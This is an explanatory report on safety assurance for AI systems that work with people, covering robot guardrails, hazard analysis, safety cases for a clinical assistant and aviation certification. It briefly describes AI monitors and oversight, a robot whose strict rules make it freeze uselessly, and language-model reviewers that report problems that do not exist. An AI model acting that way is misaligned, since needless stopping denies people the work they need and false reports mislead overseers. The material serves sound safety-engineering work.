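*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety into three kinds. Action safety concerns physical limits, such as force and distance. Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense in its context. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, but a monitor that prevents collisions would not stop it. Human-centred safety concerns whether people can predict and understand the robot well enough to work with it.

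They propose separate monitors for these risks and two points of intervention. A decision gate can reject a plan or prompt the user to clarify it, and an action gate can change or block the final movement. This division suits the different speeds of the checks, since a language model may take seconds to assess whether a plan is sensible, whereas a collision check has to run continuously.

The two gates also have to work together. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while holding the pan. A better system would make it slow down, keep a metre away instead of the usual 30 centimetres, and put the pan down somewhere else. If each gate applied its strictest rule separately, the robot might stop so often that it was useless. They argue for this design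 but do not show that it works in practice.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is funding early work on the same problem through a programme called *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments* (SAFRON). It concerns robots that follow commands in ordinary language and work in places nobody has fully specified in advance. DARPA considers current assurance methods inadequate for these robots and lists hallucination, false confidence and manipulation by users among the dangers. The programme offers up to $300,000 for a year-long study, according to MeriTalk. SAFRON invites "innovative exploratory research concepts" from individual researchers, so it is not evidence that anyone has found a solution.

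### False alarms and unsafe handovers

When danger is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous commands but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million commands, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. If the driver had to confirm the command after each alarm, they would soon do so without thinking. Braking automatically at each alarm could itself cause crashes.

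Designers can reduce false alarms by monitoring only the functions that could injure someone, or by matching the response to the danger. Briefly refusing to open a window does little harm if the alarm is false, so a monitor can do it on weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to brake hard on a motorway.

Handing over to a person is safe only if the system stays safe until that person is ready. A robot working at a table can stop and wait for an answer, but a car at speed can't, so it should slow down or keep a safe distance before it asks. A clinical assistant can usually ask at little risk because the clinician is already with the patient, but every question takes time from a short consultation.

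### Tasks without a safe fallback

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a failed train stops and the operator takes it out of service. Stopping is safe for a train in most places, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its fallback has to be able to fly it. A military drone that turns for home when its model fails may have to cross air defences it avoided on the way out.

The fallback for a clinical assistant is usually to give no advice, because no simple, trusted program can diagnose every patient. Patients then depend on the clinician's unaided judgement, which also raised safety concerns in over a third of the Kenyan records. If a military planning tool fails, staff can make the plan themselves, but they may not have the 19 minutes that this typically took in the US Air Force exercise.

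A deployer can sometimes solve the problem by narrowing the operational domain to conditions where a fallback exists. A carmaker might allow automated driving only on roads where the car can stop safely, and an operator might keep a drone within reach of a landing site. If the fallback is a person, the organisation also has to make sure that someone is available and can still do the task without the model.

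## Safety cases for a human-autonomy team

The fallback for a clinical assistant is the clinician's own judgement, so the deployer has to show that the two are safe together. Engineers first look for ways the team could harm a patient, then build an argument, supported by evidence, that each hazard is under control.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

Traditional hazard analysis often starts from a part that breaks, but a team can cause harm even when every part works. In the invented case of the three-year-old with pneumonia, the assistant followed the guideline, the physician followed the assistant's advice, and the child received a penicillin despite an allergy noted in an older record. The clinic's software had sent only the current notes, as its designers may have intended.

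System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what feedback each receives.
3. For each decision or instruction, find the situations in which it would be unsafe.
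4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen.

For the child, the loss is a serious injury, and the hazard is a prescription for a drug that is unsafe for them. One constraint is that nobody may prescribe a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy to it. In the control structure, the physician treats the child and gets feedback by examining the child. The assistant advises the physician but gets all its information from the notes. Managers set the clinic's procedures, and a vendor can change the model.

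The third step uses four standard types of unsafe action. The table applies them to the assistant and the physician.

| Type of unsafe action | Assistant | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Gives no allergy warning | Gives no antibiotic to a child with pneumonia |
| Given when unsafe | Recommends amoxicillin | Prescribes amoxicillin |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Warns after the family has left for the pharmacy | Prescribes before asking about allergies |
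| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Removes the warning when the physician edits another field | Continues the drug after a rash appears |

The fourth step is to look for causes. If the assistant gives no allergy warning, the record may not have reached it, the model may have overlooked the record, or a setting that limits pop-ups may have hidden the warning. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a better model would help with only the second.

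STPA does not produce probabilities, so an analyst cannot use it to estimate how often the model would overlook an allergy. The analyst can also miss a hazard by leaving someone out of the control structure, such as a pharmacist who substitutes one drug for another.

### Failure modes from two decision loops

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method of risk analysis that focuses on the points where a person and an AI system exchange information. "Left shifting" means doing this analysis earlier in development, when changes are cheaper. The method starts from an existing model in which the person and the machine each run a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds.

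The analyst draws the two loops side by side and marks each point where one party's action becomes something the other observes. For each point, the analyst goes through a general list of failures, adapts them to the application, and traces their causes and effects through the diagram. When the machine informs the person, six questions about its output help to find failures:

- Accuracy: how likely is an acceptable response?
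- Bias: do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always get the same response?
- Stability: does a small change in the input greatly change the response?
- Uncertainty: does the system take account of doubtful inputs and report its own confidence?
- Robustness: does performance decline gradually near the edge of the intended conditions?

The analyst also asks whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it.

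Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that recommends to air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the sequence. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a controller under a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. If the recommended sequence keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the assistant, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. The same fault can lead to opposite errors, and training controllers to avoid only one could make the other worse.

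The remedies also depend on the cause. If small changes in the data keep reordering the sequence, designers can make the assistant change its recommendation only when the new one is clearly better. If the data lie near the limits of the intended conditions, a warning could help, though the system may not detect this. Managers could also watch for controllers who accept or reject an unusual share of recommendations.

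The method is more specific about AI output than STPA is, but the paper doesn't compare the two or test whether the questions help analysts find hazards they would otherwise miss. The method also has no fixed procedure for tracing effects. Larwood and colleagues intend it to supplement established safety and human-factors analysis.

### Failures that belong to neither party alone

Some failures, such as misread intent, appear only when an analyst looks at the human and the AI system together. A physician might type "?pneumonia" to mean that pneumonia still has to be ruled out, and the assistant might take it as the diagnosis and recommend treatment. The physician could then read the recommendation as support for a diagnosis that nobody had made.

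Another is a conflict between their pictures of the situation. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find such conflicts for a single autonomous system. The analyst lists what is true in the world, what the system's data indicate (its "belief state") and what the system could do. For example, an object might be in a robot's path but missing from its data while the robot continues at full speed.

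A team needs one more column, for what the person believes. If the child really has an allergy, there are four possibilities:

- Both the physician and the assistant have the information, so either might prevent the error.
- Only the physician has it, so safety depends on the physician rejecting a confident recommendation.
- Only the assistant has it, so safety depends on a clear warning and on the physician heeding it.
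- Neither has it, so the family would have to mention it.

An analysis of the assistant alone would reduce these to two cases and would not distinguish a child whose physician knows about the allergy from one whom nobody in the room can protect.

Handover can also be unclear. AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan clinics, shows a green tick when it has no concern. Suppose a similar tool checks the diagnosis but not the dose, and clinicians take the tick to cover both. They might gradually stop checking doses, and then nobody would check them. A list of who checks what would expose the gap, but it has to appear where clinicians see it, for example beside the tick.

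### From hazards to an argument

Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, call the most widely used graphical notation for such cases. Its main elements are:

- a goal, which is a claim, in a rectangle
- a strategy, which explains how smaller claims support a larger one, in a parallelogram
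- a solution, which refers to an item of evidence, in a circle
- context, assumptions and justifications, attached to the elements they concern

An arrow with a solid head means "supported by", and one with a hollow head means "in the context of". A hollow diamond under a goal shows that nobody has yet developed the argument for it.

For the allergy hazard, the goal might be "No clinician prescribes a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy to it". The strategy could divide this into two smaller goals: every recorded allergy reaches the prescribing software, and the software blocks every matching prescription. Test results would be the solutions, and the list of related drugs would be part of the context. The diagram also shows that the argument does not cover unrecorded allergies.

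Evidence can support a claim without giving much confidence in it. The SACE guidance therefore uses black squares to mark points where a separate argument has to justify confidence in part of the case. One such point is the list of hazards, because an argument that deals with every hazard on the list is weak if the list is incomplete.

GSN also has symbols for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an argument. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite of a claim, while an undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. If a deployer claims that a model rarely gives harmful advice, a record of frequent harmful advice would rebut the claim. The fact that reviewers saw only the patients' notes would undercut the support their review gives the claim, even if the claim were true.

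### AMLAS and SACE

Researchers at the University of York have written the most detailed guidance on safety cases for AI. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learning component and divides the work into six stages: defining the component's safety role, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage ends with part of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

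The main strength of AMLAS is that it links a hazard to a measurable property of the model. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to locate any pedestrians correctly. This becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains them. There is no comparably simple measure of whether a model gives safe medical advice.

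Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider human oversight and automation bias when they decide how reliable the component has to be. In cancer screening, for instance, the required reliability depends on how closely an independent clinician examines the output. If clinicians miss 60% of a model's errors rather than 10%, the model can make only one-sixth as many errors for the same number to go undetected.

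AMLAS is hard to apply to a model bought from outside, because a closed model's vendor may not reveal how it chose the data or trained the model. Clinics that use GPT-4o also cannot retrain it from the beginning to correct unsafe recommendations. Developers were able to do this with a purpose-built model for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a study by Habli and colleagues. The model at first recommended a large, sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the developers changed the training objective and the inputs, the rate fell to 8%. AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, whereas developers train language models mostly on unlabelled text.

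SACE, first issued in 2022 and updated in July 2026, covers the whole autonomous system. It divides the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe in its intended operating context and that it remains safe if it leaves that context. Its eight stages run from defining the context and finding hazardous scenarios, through requirements and design, to verifying the system. One stage addresses recognising the edge of the context and crossing it safely.

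In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to state how people and the system share responsibility, including when a person must monitor the system and intervene. SACE refers developers to AMLAS for machine-learning components, so a closed model leaves the same gap in both. SACE covers only work before deployment. A clinical deployer would have to adapt it, because it concerns systems that can make decisions free from direct human control, whereas a clinical assistant only advises.

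### The BIG argument and the dependability view

Habli and colleagues combine these methods in one structure, the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument covers safety together with benefits, fairness and people's freedom to decide. An integrated argument connects technical claims with claims about the organisation that uses the system. A grounded argument is based on established safety practice, such as finding hazards and setting requirements to control them.

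Habli and colleagues put an ethical argument at the top of their safety case. It rests on an argument about the whole system, for which they use SACE, and arguments about the models come below that. They treat human autonomy as a safety issue because a clinician who doesn't feel free to disagree with the assistant is a weak safeguard. They also want the system argument to cover over-reliance and under-reliance.

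The BIG argument has a separate part for models bought from outside, with evidence from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The deployer therefore doesn't have to provide training records it cannot get. However, Habli and colleagues note that existing safety cases for such models deal almost entirely with dangers such as help with weapons, and that research on these safety cases is still at an early stage. The deployer has to supply evidence about medical advice in the system argument or, if it adds retrieval from medical guidelines, in the part for purpose-specific models.

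In Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability view, the safety case rests mainly on the simpler systems that guard an AI component. A vendor's secrecy therefore matters less if a suitable guard exists.

An ordinary program can check the clinical assistant's output for conflicts with recorded allergies and for excessive doses, but it cannot detect a wrong diagnosis, so the clinician has to guard against that. By Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning, the safety case would then need evidence of how reliably clinicians detect wrong diagnoses, just as it would need evidence of a software guard's reliability.

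### A worked case for the clinical assistant

The following safety case is invented, but its evidence comes from the studies of AI Consult in Kenya. The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe as an adviser to clinical officers in these primary care clinics.

Here, "acceptably safe" means that serious harm is no more common than without the assistant and that the deployer has reduced each known hazard as far as practicable. AMLAS allows a definition based on comparison with an existing system, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that often nobody has formally certified that system either. "No worse than before" is a modest standard, because reviewers in Kenya had safety concerns about over a third of clinicians' unaided first notes.

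The context includes outpatient visits by adults and children, the current local guidelines, and one fixed version of the model and its instructions. Clinicians write their own assessment before they see any advice, and the assistant cannot order drugs. The argument's strategy is to divide the top claim into claims about the model, the interface, the clinician and the monitoring of the whole team.

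| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful advice is rare enough for the checks that follow | Physicians' reviews of advice on real visits, sorted by hazard, with repeated runs | Potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records (7.8%) | The 2024 version of the tool, and few examples of any one rare hazard |
| Interface: the right information reaches the model, and clear advice returns in time | Tests of the data feed, response times and warnings about missing data | Average response time below three seconds after engineers sped it up | A fast answer can still rest on incomplete records |
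| Clinician: staff reject enough harmful advice and follow enough good advice | A trial with planted errors in these clinics, repeated after months of use | Staff wholly or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases | The rate for experienced users and for the current version |
| Monitoring: the deployer notices a change before it affects many patients | Regular expert reviews, limits set in advance and a rehearsed shutdown | Penda tracked ignored alerts and coached staff | Reviews of small samples detect changes slowly |

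The interface sub-claim is the easiest to support, because engineers can test conventional software by removing records and delaying messages. A separate program that blocks prescriptions for drugs to which the patient has a recorded allergy would also give strong evidence that one serious hazard is controlled, whatever the model recommends.

The evidence for the model and clinician sub-claims is much weaker. Clinicians adopted potentially harmful advice in 4.6% of the reviewed records. Follow-up found no patient harmed by it, but even if the records were a random sample, this result would be compatible at 95% confidence with a harm rate as high as about one patient in 490. A clinic company could not responsibly treat this result as proof of safety.

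The later randomised trial compared patients' outcomes directly, which suits the top claim better. It found no significant difference in treatment failure among 9,691 patients. But if serious harm affects one patient in 1,000 without the assistant, a trial would need about 47,000 patients, almost five times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the assistant doubled this rate. It would need even more if patients at the same clinic tended to have similar outcomes.

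The clinician sub-claim may also weaken over time. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, published in June 2026 by a UK scheme for testing AI medical devices, warns that users may scrutinise a consistently accurate device less as they become familiar with it. Human oversight may therefore be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. A trial of new users would not reveal this decline in scrutiny.

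Monitoring can help, but it takes time. If the share of records with potentially harmful advice rose from 8% to 12%, physicians would have to review about 320 records to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 50 records a week, that would take more than six weeks. Clinicians would see roughly 15,000 patients in that time, at the rate of visits in the study by Korom and colleagues. Automatic measures such as the rate of red alerts react sooner, but they could miss the problem if the model made more errors without raising more alerts.

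Current evidence could therefore support the narrower claim that the assistant improves the quality of recorded decisions without a detectable rise in treatment failure. It does not support the claim about rare serious harm, so that claim should carry GSN's hollow diamond. The deployer could still run the assistant in a few clinics, with extra physician review, while collecting evidence about rare serious harm, if a regulator and the clinics accepted the remaining risk.

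### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

People who write safety cases usually want the system approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this confirmation bias among the published criticisms of safety cases. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become a paper exercise, as an official review found after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They also accept that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that organisations adopt them largely because the idea seems sensible.

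Supporters reply that an explicit argument gives critics something definite to attack. This works only if someone independent has time to try to defeat the argument and does so. Yu and colleagues report that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and that reviewers of such cases may concentrate on presentation rather than the argument. A deployer can make the review more meaningful by stating in writing beforehand which results would stop deployment. In the clinical case, it might commit to withdrawing the assistant if staff accepted more than a set share of planted errors.

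### Putting a number on confidence

Confidence in a safety case is hard to express as a number. Suppose the top claim is true whenever all four sub-claims are true, and the deployer is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence in all four is about 81% (0.95⁴). Without assuming independence, it could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the deployer would need 98.75% confidence in each sub-claim to guarantee at least 95% overall.

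The calculation is simple, but the 95% figures would be partly guesses. No standard formula converts a small trial, a set of interviews and a software test into comparable probabilities. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend using causal models of the system and its environment to check requirements more rigorously. They still expect some uncertainty to remain because the systems and their surroundings are complex, so they call for engineers to re-examine the assurance repeatedly. A deployer can follow this advice without an overall number by recording beside each claim what evidence would lead it to revise that claim, though a decision-maker who has to approve or reject the system may reasonably find this unsatisfying.

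### When the vendor changes the model

In the worked case, a vendor's update would invalidate the reviews and repeated runs that support the model sub-claim. Most tests of the data feed would remain valid, but engineers would have to repeat the tests of response time and of how the advice appears on screen.

The deployer would also need to review the evidence about clinicians, even if the new model were better, because people may check a more accurate adviser less. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements and updating the safety case as the system changes. This would help the deployer see which evidence is out of date, but the deployer would still need to gather new evidence. If a new trial takes six months and the vendor withdraws the old model after three, the deployer may have to switch the assistant off.

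### Safety cases written or reviewed by language models

Safety cases are long and need to be kept up to date, which makes automation attractive. In a NASA study, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that proposed using language models to write arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Eight of these evaluated the models' performance, but none showed that the approach was effective for a full safety argument.

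Some studies tested a model's knowledge of the notation, whose rules are available online. Others tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one of these, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found for 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have seen the answers. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases.

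Graydon and Lehman worry most about the people involved. Checking an argument that a model has written is a different task from working one out, and nobody had measured how well engineers do such checking. The difficult part of a safety case is the thinking, so having a model write the text might save little money and tempt engineers to think less. An engineer who approves a fluent but mistaken argument is in much the same position as a physician who accepts a fluent but wrong diagnosis.

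Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, raises a similar possibility. Struggling with a safety case may help engineers produce a good one, in which case automation could remove something useful. If they instead succeed despite the struggle, help would be welcome. Bloomfield expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI may one day have to justify not using it.

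Later research gives some support for using models as reviewers. Yu and colleagues wrote formal rules for reviewing safety cases and used them to instruct four models, which reviewed cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models could find and describe some flaws, but they sometimes reported problems that did not exist or gave comments too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. Yu and colleagues scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but these scores do not measure how many dangerous flaws the models missed.

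Current models are much stronger than those in either work, so the older results probably understate what they can do. Graydon and Lehman's question about human supervision remains, and researchers could test it directly by planting serious flaws in realistic, unpublished safety cases and comparing engineers working alone, models working alone, and engineers working with models. The comparison should also include engineers with a good checklist of common defeaters, which Graydon and Lehman suggest as a simpler alternative.

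Using a model to look for defeaters is less risky than using it to write the argument, because a false objection takes up some of an engineer's time, whereas a false supporting argument could help an unsafe system gain approval. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) take the first approach with a tool called CoDefeater. The benefit disappears if engineers treat a short list of objections as proof that no others exist.

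## Certification in aviation and road transport

A clinic company can write and judge its own safety case for an assistant, but an aircraft maker needs an authority to approve its design before anyone may fly it commercially. Most car-producing countries also approve new models before sale, though US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. Aviation has gone further than road transport in writing rules for AI that works with people.

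### Assurance levels in aviation

Aviation authorities ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Engineers classify each possible failure by its severity, which sets the development assurance level (DAL) of the parts that could cause it. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for each level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|
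| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to do its job reliably | 69 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

To reach Level A, software must be traced, reviewed and tested very thoroughly, with people other than its developers doing much of the checking. The level reflects this work, not a measured failure rate. Air traffic control has a similar scale of software assurance levels.

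The severity of a failure can depend on how the crew responds. Suppose an assistant recommends a diversion airport whose runway is too short. If the crew would certainly notice, the error only delays them, and the applicant could argue for Level D. If they might try to land there, the level would be A or B. Overestimating how reliably the crew catches errors could therefore excuse the applicant from providing most of the evidence the authority would otherwise want. In its paper for the September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An applicant could answer with a simulator trial in which some recommendations contain deliberate errors.

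### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of each part and of the whole system. This process shows little about a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from its training data. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, which requires similar evidence about the data and the training. Learning assurance adds a second V to the diagram, forming a W.

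One of the use cases in EASA's 2024 concept paper is a model that finds damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. With invented details, the process would run roughly like this:

1. Engineers set the requirements, such as finding 99% of cracks longer than 2 mm, and define the materials, X-ray machines and image quality that the model has to handle.
2. They collect and label images that cover those conditions, and set some aside for the final test.
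3. They choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of success.
4. They train the model.
5. They test it on the images they set aside, which completes the first V.
6. They turn the trained model into software for the computer that will run it, often in compressed form.
7. They check that this version still performs as the trained model did.
8. They test it within the whole system against the original requirements, which completes the second V.

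An independent reviewer also checks the data and the training. Steps 6 and 7 matter because compressing a model can change its answers, so a good result at step 5 may not hold on the aircraft.

The conditions in step 1 make up the model's operational design domain (ODD), a more detailed version of the whole system's operational domain. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA calls these two descriptions a "proxy" for traceability. Although engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, they can show that it occurred under conditions they had declared and tested.

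The evidence is therefore only as good as the description of those conditions. Werner and Christensen (2026) observe in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers have no further guidance on how to write this description, and propose a standard table for it. A table works well for X-ray images, since engineers can list metals, thicknesses and machines. For an assistant that answers mechanics' questions, they could list aircraft types and editions of the manual, but not every way a mechanic might describe a noise.

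EASA also oversaw a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting the learning assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied whether data represent real use, whether a model's performance carries over to new cases, and whether the model is robust.

The steps of the W happen out of order for a general-purpose language model, because its vendor has already done steps 2 to 4 by the time an aircraft maker writes any requirements. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor also controls step 6 and could compress the model without telling anyone. The aircraft maker can still do steps 1, 5, 7 and 8, but it would have only tests of the finished product, not the evidence about data and training that learning assurance was meant to add.

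### The limits in the 2024 paper

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) covers only models that are frozen when the authority approves them. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and systems that keep learning in service. EASA mentions large language models as a kind of hybrid AI but leaves them for later issues.

EASA also expected to restrict applications in which the AI part would need Level A or B, and said it would revisit this restriction as experience grew. At first, AI could therefore help only with functions whose failure would be major at worst, and an aircraft could not depend on it alone to stay in the air.

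In ordinary aviation practice, designers can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level if an independent part protects against its failures. EASA said that applicants should not make such reductions within an AI-based subsystem. Safety engineers favour runtime monitors for foundation models, but this cautious rule gives designers less reason to put a simple monitor beside a complex model, because doing so does not lower the assurance level the model must meet.

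Although the paper is only guidance, it has affected certification through special conditions, which are extra requirements that an authority writes for a product with features the existing rules do not address. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that certification projects were already using its first two concept papers in this way. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* uses the same framework because the specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning. An applicant therefore does not have to wait for general rules, but it cannot know in advance exactly what the authority will require.

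### The first proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for binding requirements, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, from systems that inform or advise to those that share a task with the crew. It applies to supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the model finds patterns without labels. Generative AI is to be covered later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

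The proposal does not yet offer a route to certification for language models, the kind of AI that pilots and mechanics are most likely to have tried at home. Its scope does not fit how these models are trained. Developers first train them to predict text, which needs no human labels, and then usually use reinforcement learning to make them helpful.

EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that explainability and human-centred design are meant to help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The proposal builds on the concept papers, and the 2024 paper groups its human-factors guidance under five headings: explanations for the user, human-AI teaming, interface style, user errors, and system failures. The last two need different designs, because a pilot who misspeaks a runway number needs a chance to correct it, but if the assistant stops working, the pilot needs to know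 at once and be able to carry on without it.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, shows over-reliance moving from the agency's ethics objectives to its human-factors objectives. This seems right, because an applicant can test whether crews accept wrong advice. The loss of skills stays among the ethics objectives, although it weakens the human check on the system just as directly.

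EASA would also require organisations to define performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records that investigators can follow. It would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. Developers would instead retrain the model separately and introduce the new version through a documented change process. To comply, an airline that uses a vendor's model would need a contract that prevents unannounced updates.

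The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against any framework that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority. The proposal gives AI such authority at Level 2B. The association's position would keep responsibility clear, but it would rule out EASA's example of a shared descent, in which the system handles the throttle.

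A second proposal would connect these general requirements to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. EASA had planned it for 2026, but AVweb still described it as forthcoming in September. Until it takes effect, the first proposal applies to little. Approvals may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050. These dates seem late given the recent pace of AI, but they fit an industry that keeps aircraft designs in service for decades.

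### Language models and Level 3 in the 2026 draft

EASA took comments on the draft third issue of its concept paper until August 12, 2026. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that off-the-shelf models such as LLMs would need careful performance evaluation and strict limits on criticality.

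The flight time needed to demonstrate a model's reliability supports the limits on criticality. For large aeroplanes, the usual targets are at most one major failure in 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Authorities do not normally apply these figures to software, but they are a useful benchmark when the main evidence for a model is its performance. To support the target for major failures with 95% confidence, an airline would need about 300,000 hours without one. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would log that in ten months, but they would need about 82 years to log enough hours for the hazardous failure target.

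Airlines could collect those hours in what EASA calls shadow operations, in which the system runs on real flights to gather data. If nobody acts on its output, this is a safe way to find out how often the model is wrong. This wouldn't test how crews respond to the advice, so the applicant would still need trials with people.

The draft would also give credit for accidents that a system prevents. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. The proposed "net safety benefit" would allow a one-step reduction in the assurance level of an AI system that makes operations safer overall. A special EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which could never apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set floor. For ordinary software, a step from Level C to Level D would cut the number of objectives from 62 to 26.

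There is a good case for this, because people may die if a warning system arrives five years late. But an applicant would have to estimate the benefit before the system had much service experience, and the estimate would depend on how crews used it. As in the Kenyan trial, the evidence might show better decisions without showing better outcomes.

For Level 3, the draft describes two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate system emulates a human monitor. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but this is easier to argue for remote oversight because Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons. A delegated overseer would also need its own assurance, and if it used the same foundation model as the system it monitored, both could err in the same situation.

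### Trying the rules on a maintenance assistant

EASA sometimes works through its guidance with a company on a real project, under an "innovation partnership contract". One such project, with the Lufthansa Group, investigated a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model. The agenda for EASA's AI conference lists a presentation of the project by Martin Ricklin, Marcel Bauer and Urszula Szamotulska on 28 August 2025 (EASA, 2025). The agenda includes no results, so the project is evidence that an airline group wants such a tool, but not that the tool met the guidance.

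Troubleshooting is a sensible place to begin. A mechanic enters a fault message, and the assistant suggests a likely cause and the relevant page of the manual. The aircraft is on the ground, and the mechanic can test the suspected part before replacing it, so EASA's possible exemption for tools with independently verified output might apply.

The test can confirm a fault that the assistant suggests, but it cannot show that the diagnosis is complete. If the assistant suggests that a valve is faulty and the test confirms it, a damaged cable may still have caused the valve to fail. If the assistant left out the cable, the mechanic would sign off the repair with the cable still damaged. To verify the whole diagnosis, the mechanic would have to follow the manual's full procedure, and the assistant would then save little time. The airline could instead use the assistant to choose the order of the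 checks, and still require every check that the manual specifies before release.

Developers are also preparing tools for the cockpit. AVweb reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for a competition at its 2026 conference. One finalist, FOR-DEC AI from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps crews organise information, compare options and notice uncertainty. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker, but the company would still have to show that pilots keep considering options the software leaves out.

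### The US approach and the joint industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and contains no detailed objectives for applicants to meet. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training and can be assured largely before approval, from "learning" AI, which changes in service and would need continuing assurance. The agency wants to begin with low-risk uses and work within existing aviation rules as far as possible.

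The FAA also wants to avoid personifying AI. It treats an AI system as a tool for which designers and operators are responsible, whereas EASA has a level for systems that collaborate with the pilot. The two agencies may ask for similar evidence about the same product, but a manufacturer that wants approval from both would still have to describe the crew's role in two ways. The FAA's description fits a system that only gives advice better than it fits one that takes over the throttle.

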